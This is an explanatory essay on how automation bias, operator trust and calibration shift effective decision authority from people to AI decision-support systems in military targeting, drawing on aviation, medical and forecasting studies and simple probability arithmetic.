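# How automation bias and operator trust shift decision authority in military AI systems

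## What military decision-support systems do and what decision authority means

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses data and makes recommendations, such as possible targets, that a person can accept or reject. Armed forces relied on simpler computer aids for decades. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed uses a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) found that most reported uses concern particular operations and engagements, and that few details are public about any use in strategy.

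AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) differ from autonomous weapons, which, once active, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system does not have to be connected to a weapon. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the US Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover AI-DSS. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that these systems leave human judgment intact because they only shape the use of force and do not carry it out. Following one recommendation from the sensor to the strike makes that presumption easier to assess.

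### From satellite image to approved strike

What militaries call the targeting cycle runs from setting objectives through finding, approving and striking targets to assessing the results. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps describes how a machine-made recommendation moves through this cycle.

People make the first choices, though in general terms. Before any image arrives, the commander approves a list of high-payoff targets, the standards a detection must meet to count as a target, and a matrix of guidance on how to attack each kind of target.

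A satellite takes an optical or radar image, and a computer-vision model searches it for the classes of object it learned in training, such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and surface vessels. The model marks the patches that resemble a known class and leaves the rest unmarked. Militaries use the model because analysts would need far longer to search the whole image themselves. For the same reason, analysts are unlikely to check the unmarked parts.

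The Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for this work, sends the detections to the whole staff in real time. They appear inside yellow boxes on live satellite and drone feeds, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Imagery analysts accept or reject the detections, and their decisions are used to improve the model. The analysts and an artillery intelligence officer check the remaining detections against the commander's list and standards. Reviewers can remove false detections at this stage, but they are not shown launchers the model missed.

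The surviving detections pass to Target Workbench, a tool inside Maven, where they are prioritized. The officer does not say whether staff or software sets the priority. An algorithm can then propose and rank the forces able to strike a given target, and the user compares time to strike, distance and fuel before choosing one. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps developed the system, explains that the request then goes up the chain of command for approval. Once approved, the order goes digitally to the firing unit. In a January 2023 exercise, the corps sent targets this way to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and to a B-52 bomber, which dropped live ordnance in North Carolina.

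People give every approval on this path, but after the image arrives, every decision they make is about an item the model has shown them.

### Functions and systems in use

Detection in imagery came first because drones and satellites collect far more than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day's worth of the company's pictures.

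Data fusion brings many feeds onto one screen. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan define it in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* as filtering raw information from different sources and integrating it into relevant groupings before a user sees it. The fused picture therefore leaves out some of the raw information. Fusion saves a lot of labour. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staff without such tools spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

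Target nomination goes further than detection by proposing that an object, building or person may be a military target. Nominating a missile launcher takes little inference, but nominating a person can take much more, because some systems estimate a person's links to an armed group, or seniority within it, from that person's contacts. The US National Security Agency's Skynet reportedly scored people in a similar way, using phone metadata from Pakistan to find suspected couriers for terrorist groups.

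Other systems suggest courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft or other platforms with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for an option that uses only forces already on station. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new estimate of civilian harm. The officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes, but the software composed the option they are judging.

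Language models add text processing to these systems. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, said that they can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Maven users can also upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude for these functions during the war on Iran. Like a fused map, a summary leaves out information, and the reader is even less likely to notice which report is missing.

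Four systems recur in the public debate. One is the Maven Smart System, which came out of Project Maven, founded by the Pentagon in 2017. The data company Palantir is the system's main software contractor. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a CSIS researcher who calls it "essentially an overlay" that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on enemy troops. About 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. US forces have since used it in the war on Iran.

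Israel's Gospel recommends buildings and structures as possible targets, while Lavender assesses people. According to reporting by +972 Magazine, Lavender learns the traits of known militants from surveillance data and scores residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on their likelihood of belonging to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli military, which has used both systems in Gaza, describes them as tools that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence and says that human analysts always identify the targets. Much of the public detail comes from unnamed insiders, and Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that they could not verify it.

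Ukraine's Delta, which the defence ministry created with NATO partners, gives commanders maps and real-time information that help them decide where to attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) classes it as an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS). As of late 2024, there was little public evidence on how often commanders used it or with what results.

These outputs differ in how close they come to making a decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort AI-DSS by design function into description, prediction and prescription, though they note that many systems do more than one. Delta's maps are mainly description, Lavender's scores are prediction, and Maven's ranked list of strike forces is prescription. Someone reading a map still has to reach a conclusion, while someone given a prescription already has one and only has to look for a reason to reject it.

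### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right, under rules and the chain of command, to approve or refuse an action. Effective authority is the power to determine what happens in practice, regardless of who signs the approval. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reprints a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper was asserting formal authority, and his statement can be entirely true without establishing who holds effective authority.

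The two can come apart without anyone breaking a rule. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of how it happens ("real authority" is their term for effective authority). A superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several, and at first neither knows what any of them would yield. The subordinate investigates. With probability *e* he learns the payoffs and recommends the project he likes best. The superior can investigate too, and learns the payoffs with probability *E*, at a cost in time and effort *g*(*E*) that rises ever more steeply. Once informed, she picks her own favourite. If she stays uninformed, her best move is to approve the recommendation, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Let her favourite project be worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite be worth on average a fraction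 *α* of that. Her expected payoff is then:

*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*)

The middle term, (1 − *E*)·*e*, is the probability that the subordinate makes the decision and the superior rubber-stamps it, although she could have overruled him at any time.

A superior's best level of checking effort, *E*, satisfies (1 − *αe*)·*B* = *g*′(*E*), where *g*′(*E*) is the cost of a little more checking. The left-hand side shrinks as her adviser's recommendations become more frequent or better suited to her aims. A perfectly rational superior therefore checks less when her adviser is good, and loses effective authority as a result.

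Overload works in the same direction, since a superior with many subordinates must divide her effort among them. In an invented example, *B* is 1, *e* and *α* are both 0.9, and the cost of checking is half the square of her total effort. With one adviser, she informs herself in 19 percent of cases and rubber-stamps the advice in 73 percent. With ten advisers of the same quality, she informs herself in about 2 percent of cases and rubber-stamps the advice in 88 percent.

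Urgency also shifts authority down the hierarchy. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. An officer who first sees a case when the recommendation arrives is in much the same position.

Aghion and Tirole's model needs some adjustment before it fits software. A program has no interests of its own, so *α* has to stand for how closely its output, errors included, matches what a fully informed commander would choose. The model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends nothing, whereas an image classifier may return a confident label for an unfamiliar object. Finally, the model assumes that the superior knows *α*. A commander who overestimates it will check too little, and approving the recommendation is then no longer the sensible choice it is in the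 model.

### Levels of automation

Aghion and Tirole treat the recommendation as one thing, but an AI-DSS does several jobs to produce it. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale that helps describe these jobs. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, which the military calls management by consent. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts, which is management by exception. Levels 7 to 9 gradually reduce the person's role, and at level 10 the computer acts alone.

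A single level of automation describes a whole system poorly. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Cummings and colleagues apply these stages to military command, placing monitoring forces and surveillance networks under acquisition, data fusion under analysis, and planning and the rapid allocation of resources under decision selection.

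By that measure, the level of automation varies widely between satellite image and strike. The image search is highly automated, and people only accept or reject the results. The choice of weapon is at about level 3 or 4. The strike requires approval, so it is no higher than level 5.

Automating more of the analysis can reduce operators' understanding, as Cummings and colleagues illustrate with two displays for assigning missiles to missions. In preliminary results, military users agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but the condensed one, which came with a search algorithm that narrowed the options, did not give them enough detail to understand the problem fully. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the easier display made it harder for the superior to become informed.

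A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before the system or force carries it out. The phrase covers only the last of the four stages. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that it gives a false sense of security and that more human control is sometimes worse. F/A-18 fighter pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible throughout the launch. Transferring effective authority to a machine is therefore not always a failure.

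### A behavioural test

An organisation chart shows who holds formal authority. Identifying who or what holds effective authority requires observing how often operators follow the machine's output when it conflicts with their own judgment. If they follow it nearly every time, the output determines the decision in those cases, regardless of who formally approves it.

The test requires a record of what the operator thought before receiving advice. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish someone who already agreed with the machine from someone who gave in to it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin collected this record in their experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The switch rate is the share of trials in which a person changes an initial judgment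 after receiving advice. In much military practice, operators do not give an initial judgment, and those who never form one have no view of their own that the advice could contradict.

A high switch rate is not a fault in itself. Suppose an operator and a machine disagree 100 times, exactly one of them is right each time, and the machine is right in 90 cases. An operator who always yields makes 10 errors, compared with 90 for one who never yields. Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust in a system matches the system's reliability in the current conditions. It fails when the operator trusts the system too much or too little.

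Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its reliability warrants. It leads people to act on wrong machine advice (commission errors) and to fail to notice or act when the machine gives no alert (omission errors). Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that is sound or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues treat the two as distinct, since a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms.

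The test of whose judgment prevails in a disagreement has a serious limit, because people can disagree only about cases they are shown. Suppose an image contains 100 launchers, and analysts review only the 60 spots the model marks, of which 50 are launchers and 10 are farm machinery. If the analysts correctly reject all 10, their judgment has prevailed in every disagreement, and they look fully in charge on the test. But they had no say over the 50 launchers the model missed.

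A ranked list has a similar effect when operators don't have time to review all of it, because the order determines which items they see. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that AI-DSS "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Switch rates cannot measure that part of the machine's influence. To measure it, someone would have to search the raw imagery again without the model's marks.

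## Why operators follow a machine's advice or reject it

An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation may not have looked at the evidence against it, or may have seen that evidence and deferred to the machine anyway. Both are commission errors, but they have different causes and probably need different remedies. Most of what researchers know about those causes comes from studies of civilian pilots, doctors and students, and the best-known experiment is more than 25 years old.

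### Omission and commission errors in a flight simulator

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without it. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers told the aided group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map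 were always accurate.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six (3 percent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), although a glance at the instruments would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six.

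Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. But the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group, because the aid helped on the events it got right. The aided students scored almost the same as the aid's own 88 because, on average, they corrected between five and six of its mistakes and added about five of their own.

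### How over-reliance develops

In 1998 Mosier and colleagues attributed errors like these to a mental shortcut, in which people accept the machine's output instead of looking for evidence. People tend to spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can, and a ready-made answer saves a lot of it. In an earlier simulation by Mosier's group, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent complied, compared with 25 percent of pilots who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reviews this work and the research that followed it.

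In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found more automation bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. If that holds for military systems, a ranked list of strike options would produce more bias than a fused map.

Operators with several tasks may also shift their attention away from the one the machine is handling. The resulting decline in monitoring is usually called complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey found it where manual tasks compete with the automated one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, about testing the company's Autopilot in 2016. McNeill had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

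Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, though. The aided students in the simulator tracked the moving target no better than the unaided ones, so any attention they saved did not improve their main manual task. In their systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found the bias in people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis. They cautioned that few of the studies tested statistically whether people made more errors with the aid than without it, a comparison the 1999 experiment did make.

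In those single-task studies, the advice also tended to be hard to check. Military recommendations vary widely in how much effort they take to check. An analyst can compare a box around a missile launcher with the image in seconds, but checking a score that links a person to an armed group means going back through the phone records and reports behind it, if the analyst has access to them.

People do not always check a machine's advice, even when checking is easy. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) tested 120 final-year medical students on a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent, partly because students consulted less of the information that could have exposed it. The researchers expected harder tasks and interruptions to make the bias worse,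 but neither did. This result makes it less certain how much the difficulty of checking matters, although a harder prescribing task is not quite the same as advice that is harder to check.

Some operators feel that the machine shares their responsibility. In Skitka's simulated flights, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission and commission errors. The correlation with commission errors was 0.66, the highest for any attitude she measured. But the analysis included only 39 students, and they answered after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had already done.

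People can also defer to a system they doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour but preferred to use them anyway because this reduced their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this to institutional incentives rather than automation bias. The distinction makes little difference to who effectively holds authority, since the tool's output prevails in both cases.

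Over time, operators can lose the ability to do the job without the machine, and newcomers may never acquire it. Laboratory experiments rarely last long enough to measure a gradual loss of skill. Operators can also lose situational awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A NASA lecture links this loss to poor human responses when automation fails. According to the lecture, more automation brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it doesn't.

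Experience does not consistently protect people from automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and the least experienced followed it most often. In Mosier's study, however, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians also showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning when a language model gave them wrong answers.

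### Training, instructions and a second person

Skitka tested two obvious remedies, telling people to check and giving them a partner, in a second simulator experiment with 144 students. Of these, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they had to. A third group learned what omission and commission errors are, how they happen and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

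Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt reduced errors of either kind, and telling people that they must verify did not help. Teaching them about the bias reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training and 3.31 in the group that had to verify. It had no effect on omission errors, possibly because a trained person can become suspicious of a wrong instruction but has nothing to question when the machine misses an event.

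Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka's results are compatible with that, since even her best-trained group followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Her test of pairs was limited because no pair had a person whose only job was to check. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. A military reviewer with no other duties might do better, though one with a queue of other cases is closer to the co-pilots' situation.

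### Why consistently accurate systems produce more missed errors

Lyell and Coiera reported that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy is constantly high than with one whose accuracy varies between high and low. People learn from experience whether checking is worth the effort. They stop checking an aid that has been right in every recent case, but keep checking one that fails from time to time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior also checks less when her adviser is good, but she does so by calculation, whereas an operator may do it out of habit.

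*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* supports the habit explanation. The model is a computer simulation of a network of simple linked units whose connections change with experience. It reproduces the effect of varying reliability and the improvement in monitoring when the operator takes back control from time to time. If such a simple mechanism can produce these effects, complacency may not require any particular belief about the machine.

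Kahn and colleagues, in their West Point study, infer from the review that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That is plausible, but it goes beyond the review's finding, which concerns constant versus varying accuracy, not high versus low accuracy.

Making a system more accurate can make it safer even if its operators then catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 90 percent of the time. Its operators catch 70 of the 100 errors, so 30 get through. If the developers then raise accuracy to 99 percent and the operators relax, catching only one of the ten remaining errors, nine get through.

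The danger comes when conditions change. If the enemy adopts new camouflage and accuracy falls back to 90 percent, operators who still catch only one error in ten will let 90 errors through, three times as many as with the original system. These numbers are invented, but the same can happen wherever people's checking habits adjust more slowly than the system's accuracy changes. A long record of good performance therefore leaves operators least prepared for the first serious failure. It also makes formal approval look better than it is, because approving nearly everything was the right decision for most of that record.

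### Algorithm aversion after a visible mistake

People also reject good advice, often after they have seen the machine make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and used application data to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model also made predictions for the same students.

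The researchers first split participants into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more predictions. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

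People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was the better forecaster. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. The effect appeared in all four studies that varied what people saw. Two of these used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which people made 90 to 97 percent more error than the model.

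Across the five studies, 83 percent of the participants who saw both forecasters' predictions saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

Confidence ratings on a five-point scale suggest why. In the first study, people with no experience of the task rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. Confidence in the model was lower, at 2.49, among people who had seen only its results. People who had seen only their own results rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, a drop too small to be statistically significant, although they had made larger errors than the model. Confidence does not fully explain the choice, however, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human.

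The participants therefore started out trusting the model more than themselves, the attitude usually associated with automation bias. An operator could over-rely on a system in its first month and then refuse to use it after one obvious failure.

Two features of the experiments limit how far they apply to a targeting cell. Participants learned the true answer after each practice forecast, whereas targeting staff may wait a long time to find out whether a recommendation was right, or never do. Their aversion may therefore depend more on the errors they learn about than on the system's overall record. Participants also had to let the algorithm make every forecast or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, so some of the resistance seems to come from reluctance to give up control.

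### High stakes and moral discomfort

There is little evidence that people trust machines less when lives are at stake. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with a damaged engine. The flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Across 18 versions of the problem, she varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport. Students mostly followed the more reliable source, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

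In a nuclear reactor scenario, students had to decide what to do when either a computer or the gauges called for a shutdown and the other showed nothing wrong. They tended to side with whichever called for action, and this tendency was stronger when the stakes were higher because doing nothing could release radioactivity. Some apparent obedience to machines may therefore be a preference for acting, and a system that nominates targets generally proposes an action.

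Kahn and colleagues, however, cite findings that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which gives an officer a reason to reject a nomination. None of this research establishes whether the tendency to follow a machine's advice or the tendency to reject it is stronger when the action is a strike.

Earlier writers suggested that people are morally uncomfortable with algorithms because they find them dehumanising or think it unethical to leave important decisions to them. Dietvorst and colleagues note that most of these suggestions rested on anecdote, and their own experiments did not test them. They do cite Shaffer and colleagues (2013), who found that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. The Canadian judges and lawyers expected the opposite, that using the tool would protect them. Relying on a machine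 probably attracts blame in some institutions and deflects it in others, and an armed force can influence this through what it chooses to investigate and punish.

### Low automation bias does not mean high aversion

Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as distinct rather than as two ends of one scale. They accept that a person who trusts a system too much cannot also be averse to it, but not that less of one means more of the other.

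In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, the operator who always yielded accepted all 10 pieces of wrong advice, and the one who never yielded rejected all 90 pieces of sound advice. A third operator, who checks well, might accept one wrong piece and reject four sound ones, making few errors of either kind and only five in total.

Low aversion does not imply high bias either, as the third operator shows. One person can also have both faults, though not about the same case. An analyst might accept nearly everything the system flags in open desert and reject nearly everything it flags in towns after one embarrassing mistake there, even though the system is less reliable in the desert. The analyst's average trust could look reasonable. An armed force that measures only how often its staff accept wrong advice will miss this pattern, and it may reward people for rejecting advice indiscriminately.

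### Thinking shortcut or excess trust

Researchers still disagree about what automation bias is. Mosier and Skitka developed the view that people take a shortcut, failing to look at contrary evidence because the machine has given them an answer. Parasuraman and Manzey support the view that people overtrust the machine, relying on it because they think it is better than it is.

Skitka's aircraft scenario tested whether people follow a machine because they discount other evidence or because they fail to check it. If they discount it, they should prefer the flight computer even with the gauge readings in front of them. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01, or almost no preference. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from a failure to check. The simulator students put their aid's reliability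 at about 82 percent, when it was 94 percent by Skitka's measure, and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The scenario result is weaker than the average suggests. The students were making imaginary choices and were given each source's reliability as a percentage, which few operators have. The average also combines two clusters of students, one that tended to favour the computer and another that tended to favour the gauges. It is unclear whether the more trusting students in the simulator made more errors, because Skitka's text and her table of correlations imply opposite answers.

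More recent experiments record people's own judgments before they receive advice, and some people still defer to it. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), discussed by Jovchevski and colleagues, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own estimate. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 wrong that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Those 38 cases are 7 percent of the total, which alone does not prove excess trust, since anyone who sometimes follows an imperfect adviser will sometimes be misled. But when the experts adopted contradictory advice, it made their estimates worse more often than it improved them.

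Inattention less easily explains the results of an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Participants in a trust game studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent when they received advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

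Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that automation bias takes two forms. It is weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong when a person considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They argue that an error counts as automation bias only if someone with the right expertise and a reasonable workload could have consulted the evidence. This condition matters for targeting, where an analyst may have nothing to compare a recommendation with. Retraining the analyst would not help in that case, because the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

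Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a fault in the user's attitude, which leads organisations to choose training or new procedures even when the cause is something else. If operators are not looking at the contrary evidence, the remedy is to put it beside the recommendation, make it quick to check and reduce the workload. Warnings that the system is fallible will do little, since the simulator students already knew that. If operators look at the evidence and defer anyway, showing them more of it will not be enough. They need to know how reliable the system is in the current conditions, and they may need tools that make them state their own reasons before they accept its advice.

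Information about the system has to be chosen carefully, because it can increase trust that is already too high. In 2002 Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants trusted the aid more when the researchers also explained why it might err.

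## How much trust a recommendation deserves: calibration in numbers

An analyst who accepts nine recommendations out of ten could be trusting a system too much or too little, depending on how often the system is right and how much harm a mistake does. Much of this can be worked out with simple arithmetic, and some of the results are far from what most people would guess.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does with the automation. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and lack of time. An officer who doubts a target list may approve it anyway because checking would take hours. A log of approvals therefore records reliance and is weak evidence of trust.

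Lee and See divide poorly calibrated trust into overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust, which falls short of them. They add two further properties, resolution and specificity, because an operator whose trust is right on average can still be wrong about most individual cases.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An analyst who is equally confident in detections from a clear image and a cloudy one has poor resolution.

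Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each part of a system according to its own record. Good vehicle detection doesn't show that the same software writes good strike plans. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Trust also carries over between systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated car tended to bring their trust in it to other, possibly less capable ones. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as the system's capability changes.

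### Why 99 percent specificity can mislead

Statisticians use "specificity" in an unrelated sense, for the share of negative cases that a test correctly does not flag. In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 residents, of whom 2 percent, or 20,000, are fighters. A classifier finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, so its specificity is 99 percent. It flags 18,000 fighters and 9,800 other people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 18,000 out of 27,800, or about 65 percent.

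In general, if *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters the classifier finds and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *s*·*p* / (*s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

More than one in three flags are wrong, although a specificity of 99 percent may seem to mean that only one in 100 is. The classifier wrongly flags only 1 percent of civilians, but there are 49 civilians for every fighter. Overall accuracy is no more helpful, because the classifier labels 98.8 percent of the residents correctly and a program that flagged nobody would label 98 percent correctly.

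People often overlook the share of true cases in the population, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) illustrates it with breast-cancer screening. If 1 percent of women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have the disease. Physicians have mistaken the 80 percent detection rate for the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

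The term "false positive rate" can mean either the share of civilians whom the classifier flags, which here is 1 percent, or the share of flagged people who are civilians, which is 35 percent. Wolf's legal study *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) defines it as the share of non-targets wrongly classified, but one of its numerical examples uses the share of classified people who are not targets. A commander who hears that a system has a 1 percent false positive rate needs to ask which number it is.

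### What a human reviewer adds

A human reviewer can remove some of the 9,800 false flags, but the number depends heavily on what evidence the reviewer has. Suppose one reviewer has separate evidence, such as drone footage or an informant's report, and catches half the false flags while wrongly rejecting a tenth of the true ones. Suppose another sees only the evidence the classifier used, and catches a tenth of the false flags while rejecting no true ones.

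| | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Review with the same evidence | 18,000 | 8,820 | 67% |
| Review with separate evidence | 16,200 | 4,900 | 77% |

The percentages of errors caught are assumptions, but a reviewer with the same evidence will probably catch few errors, because the classifier flags a civilian when that person's records resemble a fighter's. A fighter's brother may phone him every day, and a shopkeeper may get calls from a dozen fighters. A reviewer who opens the same phone records finds the same suspicious pattern. The reviewer may notice a mistyped number, but the records don't show that the calls were about family or groceries.

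Wolf distinguishes between reviewers who judge a proposed target by the machine's own data and reviewers who apply a feature the machine has not used. He doubts a person could retrace the whole classification in the time available. But a new feature helps only if it separates fighters from the people the classifier confuses with them. According to the +972 Magazine report, whose accuracy is disputed, operators checking Lavender's output verified only that the target was male. If a tenth of the people wrongly flagged in the invented territory were women and all the fighters were men, that check would produce the result in the table's middle row.

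Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice. In the example, a flag is 90 times as common among fighters as among civilians, so it raises the odds that a person is a fighter from 1:49 to 90:49, a probability of about 65 percent. If a reviewer then reads the phone records behind the flag, finds them just as convincing and treats them as independent evidence, the reviewer will multiply the odds by 90 again and become more than 99 percent sure. The probability is still about 65 percent, because the flag was already based on those records.

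Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this error correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, its effect depends on how much of the machine's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, advice helps even people who double-count the shared information. When it is intermediate, advice from a weak system makes their decisions worse than no advice would. When it is large, either the person alone or the machine alone always does better than the person with advice. The model covers only decision quality, so it does not settle whether a machine should ever approve a strike alone.

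A person and a machine can also make the same mistakes without seeing the same file. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows that an AI's estimates are informative but not how informative. If the two sides' errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person can always gain by giving the AI's estimate a small weight. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a gain is guaranteed only when

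*γ* < *δ*·*n*

where *γ* is the most that the errors could vary together, *δ* is the least that the AI's estimates vary with the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. The more errors they share, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person. In forecasting and social-science data, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models did tend to err in the same direction. Instructing the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it.

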